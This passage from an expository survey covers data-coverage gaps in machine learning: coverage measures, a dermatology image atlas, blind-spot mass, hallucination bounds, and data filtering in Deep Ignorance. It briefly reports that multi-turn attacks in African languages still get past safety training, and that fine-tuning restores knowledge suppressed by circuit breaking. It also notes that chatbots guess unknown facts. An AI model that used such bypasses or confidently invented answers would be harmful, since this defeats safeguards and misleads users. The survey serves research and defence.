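Plumb and colleagues had removed narrow combinations from their pictures of shapes without causing any blindspots. The results probably differ because one rule about squares fitted all of those pictures, whereas sex, age, race and marital status predict re-offending only weakly. Patterns that a tree learns from Hispanic men and non-Hispanic women may not hold for Hispanic women.

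### Distance instead of categories

Age and location do not come in categories, and cutting them into bins creates arbitrary borders, such as one between a "young" applicant of 35 and an "old" one of 36. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, use neighbourhoods in place of patterns. They rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1. A dataset $D$ then covers a point $q$ if at least $k$ records lie within a distance $\rho$ of it:

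$$|\{t \in D : \Delta(t, q) \leq \rho\}| \geq k$$

Here $\Delta$ is ordinary straight-line distance. They again suggest about 30 for $k$, but the radius is harder to choose. One proposal is to make the neighbourhood big enough to hold, say, twice $k$ records if the data were spread evenly. With 10,000 records and $k = 30$, the neighbourhood has to fill 0.6% of the space. For two attributes, this means a circle with a radius of 0.04. For ten attributes, the radius is 0.55, so two people can differ by half the range of an attribute and still count as similar. This definition works well for two attributes, such as map coordinates, but is of little use for hundreds.

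They also propose adjusting the radius until a chosen share of the space, perhaps 10%, is uncovered. This identifies the worst-covered places, but it will find gaps in any dataset, however good.

The experiment with the cat's ear comes from this paper. When the experimenters put the missing points back, the share of cat points in the patch that the classifier missed fell below 2%, so the gap had caused the errors. They ran a similar test on roads in North Jutland, Denmark, where models predicted altitude from longitude and latitude. After they removed the training points in one cell of the map, the mean squared error was close to zero overall but 714.8 in that cell. The cell's error fell to 29 when they put the points back.

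They had picked the cell because its altitude varied a lot, which made it hard to predict from its surroundings. Asudeh and colleagues stress that users can't tell an "ear-like" gap from a harmless one by coverage alone, and they offer coverage as a warning to weigh with other evidence.

### Thin regions in an atlas of skin images

Photographs don't come with their attributes recorded. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public collections of skin images into SkinMap, an atlas of 1,135,082 images. They used several networks, some trained on images alone and others on images with captions, to place every image in a single embedding.

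Most of the pictures lacked full patient details, so the team trained simple classifiers to predict the missing details from the embedding. This raised the share of pictures with a skin type by 97 percentage points, which means nearly all the skin types in the atlas are estimates. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed with the estimates more than with one another. But if labelled pictures of dark skin are rare, the estimates may be least reliable for the groups the atlas is meant to count.

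According to these estimates, the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale make up 5.8% of the pictures, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children make up 3.0% of the pictures, compared with 31.2% of visits. The atlas still has about 66,000 pictures of the two darkest types, so their overall shortage is one of proportion, but narrower groups have too few examples. The share of diagnostic codes with atlas pictures of the darkest skin has stayed close to zero for years.

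New collections have done little to change this. For each year, Gröger and colleagues measured the distance between new pictures and their neighbours, and compared it with the same measure for pictures redrawn at random from earlier years. The two distances have become nearly equal, apart from a jump in 2024, when a large set of total-body photographs was added.

Gröger and colleagues also examined the densest and sparsest 2.5% of the embedding. The dense regions contained common moles and patches of skin that were nearly indistinguishable. The sparse regions often contained pictures unrelated to dermatology, damaged images, and photographs with most of the skin hidden. A developer who tried to fill every sparse region would therefore collect many useless images. They suggest using low density to find such pictures and remove them.

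### Holes in an embedding

Thin regions contain a few pictures. To look for regions with almost none, the team used *persistent homology*, a branch of mathematics that detects holes in the shape of a set of points. Suppose someone photographs a one-handed clock at each of the twelve hours, and a network places the photographs evenly around a circle of radius 1. Discs of equal radius then grow around the points. When their radius reaches 0.26, neighbouring discs touch and form a closed ring around an empty middle. When it reaches 1, the discs meet at the centre and the hole closes. The difference, 0.74, is the hole's *persistence*. Randomly scattered points also enclose small holes, but most of these close soon after they form, so a hole with high persistence is more likely to reflect the real shape of the data. In embeddings with more than two dimensions, the method uses balls instead of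 discs.

In the atlas, the hole with the highest persistence lay among pictures whose records mostly mentioned nails, nail disease and nail psoriasis. A second hole lay among dermoscopy images (taken through a lit magnifier) of the legs, head and neck. Gröger and colleagues interpret such holes as valid clinical appearances missing from the data. They call them "unknown unknowns", although no classifier has made any predictions here, and so none has made a confident error.

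The clock shows why this interpretation needs checking. The centre of its circle would correspond to a clock whose hand points in no direction, which no one can photograph. More photographs make the hole more prominent. With 60, one for each minute mark, the discs touch at a radius of 0.05 but still don't fill the middle until the radius reaches 1, so the persistence rises to 0.95. Skin images could contain similar holes, for instance if the camera angle varied or if no real condition lay between two groups of diseases.

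The case for the nail hole is stronger, because a separate count of the records also found few nail images. The count is good evidence that nail images are scarce, but it doesn't establish that the missing ones belong in the hole. Gröger and colleagues could test this by collecting a few hundred new nail images and adding them to the embedding. If the new images fell on the hole's border with the old ones, the hole would probably represent a kind of image that can't exist, or be a product of the networks that made the embedding.

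Persistent homology can also miss a real data gap. If nobody photographed patients over 65, the missing pictures might lie beyond the edge of the data, where no ring of points surrounds them.

An expert can read the pattern "pregnant man" and rule it out as impossible, but a hole in the data is defined only by its border, so there is no description for the expert to judge. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From Modalities to Propositions*, avoid this difficulty by turning pictures into something like a table of records. A language model breaks the description of each driving scene into short statements, such as "pedestrian crossing street" and "street is wet", and merges different wordings of the same fact. A developer can then look for statements, or combinations of them, that occur in an evaluation set but hardly ever in the training set. However, somebody has to decide which facts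 matter. By default the method removes most colours, sizes and quantities, so a shortage of yellow ambulances might never show up.

### Blind-spot mass

A list of gaps doesn't tell a developer how often the model will meet them. Pal and colleagues try to put a number on this. They divide the possible inputs into states and add up the probabilities of the thin ones, meaning those with fewer than $\tau$ samples. The result is the *blind-spot mass*:

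$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ in deployment, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurs among $n$ samples. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the road-sign example, the signs at dusk and the hand-painted signs are thin at a threshold of 30, so the blind-spot mass is 7.5%.

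$P(x)$ is unknown except in invented examples, so it has to be estimated. The simplest estimate, called the *plug-in* estimate, is the state's share of the sample, $N_n(x)/n$. It gives a probability of zero to every state that did not occur in the sample. At a threshold of 1, only those states count towards the blind-spot mass, so the plug-in estimate of that mass is always zero.

The *Good–Turing* estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does better. Let $f_r$ be the number of states that occur exactly $r$ times. The estimated probability of all unseen states together is

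$$\hat{B}_n(1) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, take one sample out of the dataset and ask whether its state occurs among the others. It doesn't if the state was a singleton, meaning that it occurred only once. The share of samples for which this is true, $f_1/n$, is a reasonable guess at how often the next sample will bring a new state. (A similar count of singletons bears on false statements by language models.)

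The same reasoning works for higher thresholds, although Pal and colleagues give the formula only for a threshold of 1. If a state occurs $r+1$ times, removing one of its samples leaves $r$, so the estimated total probability of all states seen $r$ times is $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$. Suppose that among 100 samples, 12 states occur once, 5 occur twice and 4 occur three times. At a threshold of 3, the two estimates are as follows.

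| How often the state was seen | Plug-in | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 × 12/100 = 0.12 |
| Once | 1 × 12/100 = 0.12 | 2 × 5/100 = 0.10 |
| Twice | 2 × 5/100 = 0.10 | 3 × 4/100 = 0.12 |
| Total blind-spot mass | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Another advantage of Good–Turing over patterns and holes is that no expert has to rule out impossible states. It estimates the total probability of the unseen states without listing them, and impossible states add nothing to that total.

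### The figure of 95%

Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at a threshold of 5 in two unrelated datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and the other of 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that training data will thinly cover most of the inputs a deployed model receives, and that this is a general property of machine learning.

The abstract says that Good–Turing estimation produced the numbers, but the methods section says that they are all plug-in estimates. With so many rare states, correcting this would, if anything, raise the figure. The choice of states is a more serious problem. For the admissions, a state is the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. A mass of 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions can include at most two codes that appeared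 five or more times. This is expected when 275 admissions are spread over a long list of diagnoses, and we can infer little from it about a hospital with 100,000 admissions on file.

For the sensors, the figure comes from an especially fine division, used only for this comparison, that splits each activity by small differences in the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The five activities whose counts the paper gives have between 122 and 307 recordings each, so none would be thin at a threshold of 5 if activity alone defined the states. If the division were so fine that every recording was its own state, the mass would be 100%. Both datasets came out at 0.949, but this may be only a coincidence between two arbitrary divisions.

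In a third dataset, of 1,533 five-second recordings from two people wearing motion sensors, the blind-spot mass rises each time the same recordings are divided more finely. Dividing by activity gives 14 states, with an average of 110 recordings each. Adding six levels of tilt gives 44 states, with an average of 35, and adding three levels of intensity gives 78, with an average of 20. Pal and colleagues see the finer division as closer to real use, which is true if tilt affects the classifier's errors, but otherwise the extra states only make the data look thinner.

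The recordings also represent deployment conditions poorly. Each one overlaps the next by half, although the theory assumes independent samples. In the wrist-sensor data, forward and backward falls make up 15% of the recordings, a far larger share than in daily life.

Pal and colleagues also derive what they call a coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling:

$$Acc = (1 - B_n(\tau))\,Acc_{sup} + B_n(\tau)\,Acc_{blind}$$

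$Acc_{sup}$ is accuracy on the well-covered states and $Acc_{blind}$ is accuracy on the thin ones. The equation holds for any classifier and any division into two parts, because overall accuracy is a weighted average. It sets no ceiling on overall accuracy until $Acc_{blind}$ is known, and counting samples cannot determine that value. With a blind-spot mass of 95% and an accuracy of 98% on the rest, overall accuracy is 33% if the classifier is right about 30% of the thin states, and 97% if it is right about 97% of them, as with the road signs at dusk.

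### From states to an agent's next step

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), by two of the same researchers, extends the method to AI agents that carry out office procedures. The researchers count pairs of a state and an action as well as states alone, because such an agent has to choose a next step. An agent may have thousands of past cases of a situation but few examples of one of the steps that people take in it.

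The data are a company's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. The table gives the blind-spot mass at a threshold of 1,000.

| What defines a state | States | Pairs | Mass of thin states | Mass of thin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also type of item and invoice rule | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also value and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

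The abstract's comparison of 1.65% with 12.53% makes the effect of refinement look larger than it is. Both figures come from the finest division, but the first uses a threshold of 50 and the second a threshold of 1,000. With the threshold held at 1,000, refinement raises the share of mass in thin pairs from 3.2% to 12.5%. The 1.65% figure also suggests that 95% is not typical, since it comes from a large log and a threshold ten times the one that gave 95% before.

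Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent, with no language model in it, from the first 80% of cases. In each state, it takes the most common past step. It hands the decision to a person if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, if past steps varied too much, or if too much money is at stake. On the remaining cases, with a medium limit on variation, the agent's own decisions matched the recorded step 64% of the time. The test counts any other step as an error, even one that would have worked just as well. People had taken different steps in what the log records as the same situation, so an agent that always takes the most common one must disagree with some of them. The errors did not come from a lack of examples of the state, because the agent acted only in states with at least 50.

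### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

A count of examples is also misleading if the examples are bad. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that developers can use to train or test language models on harmful content. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French, which have different amounts of material, and examined each language's part of each dataset separately. They found that a claim such as "covers 14 languages" was often a poor guide to the quality of the data in any one language.

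One clear example is UbuntuGuard, a collection of safety policies and conversations in African languages. UbuntuGuard put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, including machine translation, an automatic quality score with a minimum of 70, and a check of 20 samples by one native speaker.

| Text | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies failed the standard set by the makers, who released them anyway. Hausa seems well covered by item count, with 1,656 training items to Swahili's 1,899, so only the score shows the problem. Hausa conversations scored well, which suggests that the trouble lay with long formal documents rather than with Hausa itself.

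Other problems inflate the counts. One Swahili resource is advertised as having 101,014 labelled items, but it combines three earlier collections, and some of the same tweets appear in four of the audited datasets. A Hausa test set has 986 items according to its paper, but the released version had 300. The labels can also be doubtful. On one set of Kenyan posts, agreement between annotators was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

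Onuoha and colleagues also recorded which harms each language's data cover, and whether the text was originally written in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | original | original | original and translated |
| Harassment | original | original | original and translated |
| Self-harm | none | adapted translations | original and translated |
| Extremism | none | original, in part | translated |
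| Sexual content | translated | adapted translations | original and translated |
| Misinformation | synthetic or translated | original | translated |

The audit found data in Hausa and data about self-harm, but no data about self-harm in Hausa, so "Hausa, self-harm" is an uncovered pattern in the sense used for the COMPAS records. Most other entries have enough examples to count as covered, but the examples are of poor quality. Translated examples of sexual content, for instance, are likely to miss the euphemisms that Hausa speakers use. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers collected political tweets around an election, but French has none. The amount of material in a language therefore does not fully predict where its gaps are.

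These judgments are less firm than the translation scores. One person assessed each language's part of a dataset, and the team did not measure how closely a second person would have agreed. They found the same fault in many of the datasets. They also say their search probably missed some Hausa and Swahili resources.

The audit offers only indirect evidence that the gaps cause failures. In one small test it covers, with 14 prompts per language, refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to 40% in Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues also cite Marx and Dunaiski, who found in 2026 that translating a single harmful request into an African language no longer gets past most models' safety training. Spreading the request over several turns of conversation still works 42–71% of the time. The Hausa and Swahili data contain no original conversations of that kind, which is consistent with the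 gaps causing failures. But Onuoha and colleagues add that these multi-turn attacks succeed about as often in English, which has far more safety data, and that they don't know what any company trained its models on.

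## Language models and facts their training text lacks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and it writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to make the text in a large collection more probable. If something is missing from the collection, the model has to infer it from the text that is there. The collection has enough examples of grammar for the model to finish a sentence nobody has written before, but those examples don't reveal a stranger's birthday.

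### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala study facts of this sort, which they call arbitrary because nothing else in the training text determines them. Another of their examples is who ate what for lunch, where and why. They prove a lower limit on how often a pretrained model generates *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements), even if its training text contains no errors.

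The limit depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a language model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the kind of text it learned from. Their simplest bound holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \frac{f_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

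Here $n$ is the number of training documents, $f_1$ is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, and $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false claims of the type in question. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate of how often a new document would state a fact that the training text lacks. The same estimate was also used to measure blind-spot mass.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one claim of this type, and that all these claims are true. It also assumes *regularity*, which means that, given the training text, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in future text.

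Suppose the first term of the bound is 20%, meaning that facts missing from the training data make up about 20% of new statements. A model that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood, but it gives these missing facts zero probability. Its miscalibration is therefore about 20%, which reduces the bound to about zero. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to claims absent from its training data. Because it can't distinguish the true claims from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

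A model can memorise a birthday from a single obituary, so it can get a fact right even if the fact appears only once in its training text. The number of birthdays that appear once matters because it indicates how many others the text leaves out.

### A birthday example

The 2023 bound gives no information about birthdays at this level of confidence. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or about 82%. The bound is better suited to claims about what someone ate for lunch, which have far more false versions.

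A later theorem covers birthdays, and also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and only one way of writing it. The *singleton rate* $sr$ is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

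$$\text{error rate} \geq sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration.

If 20 million people appear exactly once in 100 million training examples about birthdays, the singleton rate is 20%. The second term of the lower bound subtracts 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data and guesses the rest at random. Their upper bound on its error rate is 20.1%, so the singleton rate is a close estimate of how often it is wrong. At the same singleton rate, the lower bound is only 7.7% with a million examples and falls below zero with 10,000.

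According to the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The first percentage, the singleton rate, is a share of training examples, not of people. If 100 training examples mention four celebrities 20 times each and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 24 people appear only once. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often it occurs in the training data, so users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors.

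The proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels answers valid or invalid. Half the test answers are real and half are random wrong ones, and the classifier labels an answer valid if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Apart from the small terms, the language model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's.

If a person's birthday was not in the training data, the model does not depend on the true date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates for this person. It rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability 100/365, so its average error rate on the two is one half. Any other number of accepted dates gives the same result. If such birthdays account for 20% of the questions, they contribute 10 percentage points to the classifier's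 error rate, and doubling this gives 20% again.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real answers and the share of generated answers to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If it were not zero, the model could fit its training text better by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the rest so that the total remains one, and a flexible model would learn to do this.

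### Must the model answer?

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated to ordinary text. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, whereas chatbots have had further training. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

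Chatbots often guess when they don't know a fact. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such guessing to the way developers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. When "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average. The paper suggests stating a required confidence $t$ in each question, giving one point for a correct answer and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is only 50% sure would lose 4 points on average by answering and none by abstaining.

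A small test suggests that instructing a model to abstain can prevent many unsupported answers when the model can check the evidence in its prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests older OpenAI models with an instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. On 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave unsupported answers 6% of the time. The result may not carry over to facts a model has to recall, because noticing that a passage is missing from the prompt is probably easier than recognising that a birthday was missing from trillions of words of training text.

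The regularity condition is also open to objection. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can fill in lunches nobody recorded. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that predictable eaters weaken their bound. They also prove a version that drops the assumption about future probabilities and keeps only the one about truth, but its third term grows with the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version becomes vacuous once the corpus passes a certain size, roughly the number of unseen claims divided by the number of facts. For birthdays, that is a few hundred documents. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes that the answers are random and independent.

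The theorem does not explain every invented fact. Most published articles appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make up references. A gap in the training text is therefore a doubtful explanation when models do make them up, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one alternative.

### Varying the share of facts seen once

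Nobody can count the facts that appear only once in a web-sized corpus, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore built training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

The first experiments used very simple models that choose each entry in a record based only on the entry before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts, each made up of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. At the top end, the bound can hold only if miscalibration was also around 50%, and miscalibration did rise with the share of facts seen once. But such a model can also err by combining two films it has seen that share a director, so some of the errors may come from its using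 only the previous entry rather than from gaps in the training data.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the share was low.

Their most surprising result came from deliberately worsening the model's calibration. They trained the smaller T5 on data with 27.65% singletons, and late in training began showing it a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%, which fits the theorem, in which miscalibration lowers the limit. But with GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

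The repetition did not supply the facts T5 lacked. When the researchers prompted it for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same, whereas a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made T5 more likely to generate statements in which it had high confidence. They warn that the model might bring up the repeated facts too often, and they propose repeating singletons instead of random examples because singletons are the facts most prone to hallucination. The proof only partly supports that idea, because the errors it shows must occur concern facts absent from the model's training data.

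### Removing a subject on purpose

A developer may want a model to lack certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce language models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone can retrain the model to undo its safeguards. The researchers reasoned that nobody could easily add knowledge the model had never acquired.

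They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The stricter of two filters discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the other filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list would have discarded, and removed 4.96%. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so a filtered model's ignorance could not come from having less data overall. Lippmann and colleagues needed random removal to control for this in their experiment with film reviews.

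The standard test uses multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to the hazard. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but the loss was less complete. The researchers observed no decline in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

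Facts about a particular organism don't follow from a rule that a model can learn from the remaining data, unlike the labels of the missing shapes in Plumb and colleagues' tests. The filter also removed a whole subject and most of the related text. A larger model might still work out some of the missing facts from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to compete with the best models of this size, let alone larger ones, and they stopped adding training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard test.

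Further training shows whether a model lacks knowledge or a safeguard only suppresses it. The researchers applied *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model with circuit breaking quickly recovered its knowledge of the subject, although the new text was unrelated to it, so the model must still have had that knowledge. The filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not improve. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

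The gap closed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they had learned from their general training how to find answers in a passage. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models impaired this ability on the hazardous subject, though no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

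O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fill the gap with false information, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. They guess that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions. If so, part of a score on biology questions reflects familiarity with the vocabulary, even after the researchers had removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

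### Missing word sequences

Few developers have a list of the facts their training text omits, but anyone with access to the text can search it for exact strings. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether such searches help predict a model's errors. They used the RedPajama models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters, because nearly all of their training text was public. With an index of 1.3 trillion tokens, they could count how often any short sequence occurs. The table gives, for three sets of questions, the percentage of sequences that never occur in the text.

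| Question set | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.03% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open | 0.06% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| CoQA | 0.02% | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.8% |

A four-token sequence is often shorter than four words, since a single word can take several tokens. "Manifesto" takes three. If each four-token sequence counted as a state in Pal and colleagues' sense, more than a fifth of those in the NQ-Open questions would be blind spots.

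The counts were weak predictors of whether the model answered correctly. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the model answers from memory, it was somewhat more likely to be right on questions made of common sequences, with an AUROC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance). On CoQA, where the model reads the answer off a passage, how common the question's wording was made no measurable difference. The probability the model gave to its own answer predicted correctness better than any count on all three datasets. One count was useful on CoQA, how often the answer itself occurs in the training text, but its link with correctness weakened when the researchers scored answers less strictly.

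Zhang and colleagues then trained small decision trees to separate right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each. Adding the best counts to the model's probabilities raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain overstates the value of the counts. The 58.8% baseline is poor, since a single cut-off on the model's probability already reached 64.2%. The tree with counts had also learned to recognise a group of wrong outputs that consisted only of "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in the prompt, and these outputs reflect a formatting fault rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

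The absence of a phrase from the training text is a poor measure of what a model doesn't know, mainly because words can be combined in so many ways. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible four-token sequences. A text of 1.3 trillion tokens can contain at most one in five million of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but many are ordinary English. One of the missing sequences was "asked king to send him", and a model that has learned the words and the grammar does not need to have seen it in training. An exact search can also miss a fact because the text states it in different words from the question.

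Common wording in a question doesn't show that the training text contains the fact. "When was she born?" is familiar wording whoever "she" is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, the opening words "Published on Feb" occur thousands of times in the training text but have no bearing on authorship. They cite an earlier study by Kandpal and others, which counted mentions of the people and things a question is about and found that models answer less accurately when those mentions are rare. This count is a better guide to whether the fact is there, although a page can mention a person without giving her birthday.

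### Rare facts in current models

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, finds that larger models and more data have improved average performance, but models remain unreliable on rare facts. It groups these facts by whether they are rare because of their language, culture, specialised field or date. One study it cites found that models accurately rank American holidays by popularity but do much worse with important events in regions that have less text online. Another found that models answer bar exam questions well but invent local statutes and lower-court rules.

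The review also explains why a model may fail to state a fact that its training text contains. A fact that appears once in training changes the model's parameters only slightly, and later updates from common text can overwrite the change. Programs that split text into tokens keep common English words whole but cut a rare name into many pieces, which makes the name harder to learn. Further training that penalizes wrong answers can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions. Finally, many systems generate text from only the most probable tokens, which may exclude the right token for a rare fact. In these last two cases, adding documents may be the wrong remedy, because the model has already learned the fact but doesn't state it.

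Putting information in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. Badhe and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which openly available models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Unlike the abstract in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, a list of symptoms doesn't contain the answer, and a model that has hardly ever read about a disease can't connect the symptoms with it.

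### Gaps in what a chatbot can find

Training text can't include events that happen after developers collect it. Many chatbots search the web to make up for this. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found search reduces hallucinations, but they add that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing reliable.

When a chatbot can search the web, the gap that matters may be in what the web contains rather than in the training text. The filtered models' success with supplied abstracts suggests that a chatbot can use a passage well even when the subject is missing from its training text, but the same ability would let it repeat a false passage. Manipulators who fill a data void, as they did after the Sutherland Springs shooting, could mislead such a chatbot even if its developers chose the training text carefully.

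A chatbot may cite propaganda even if nobody has corrupted the model. To find the cause, a tester can check what else the search could have returned. If reliable reports were available and the chatbot didn't use them, the problem is how it ranks or reads sources. If only propaganda was available, the cause is a data void, and the chatbot should report that it found too little information. The tester can also ask again with search switched off. If the false claim persists, it may come from the training text.

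## Language models that fail on what their training text contains

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Its training text must have connected the two names somewhere, so the failure was not due to a missing fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues used the term *reversal curse* for this pattern, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn to answer "who is B?".

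### The reversal curse

For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) needed to control every appearance of the facts they tested, so they had GPT-4 invent celebrities and matching descriptions. They made three sets of 30 facts. In the first, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed. They wrote 30 versions of each sentence, keeping the name and description in the same order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on them. They then asked the models about the first two sets in new wording. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

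| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly instead of a name.

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models. Larger models and a larger dataset did not help. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt.

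Next-word training offers an explanation. If A comes before B in a sentence, the part of the training loss that concerns the two names is

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A)$$

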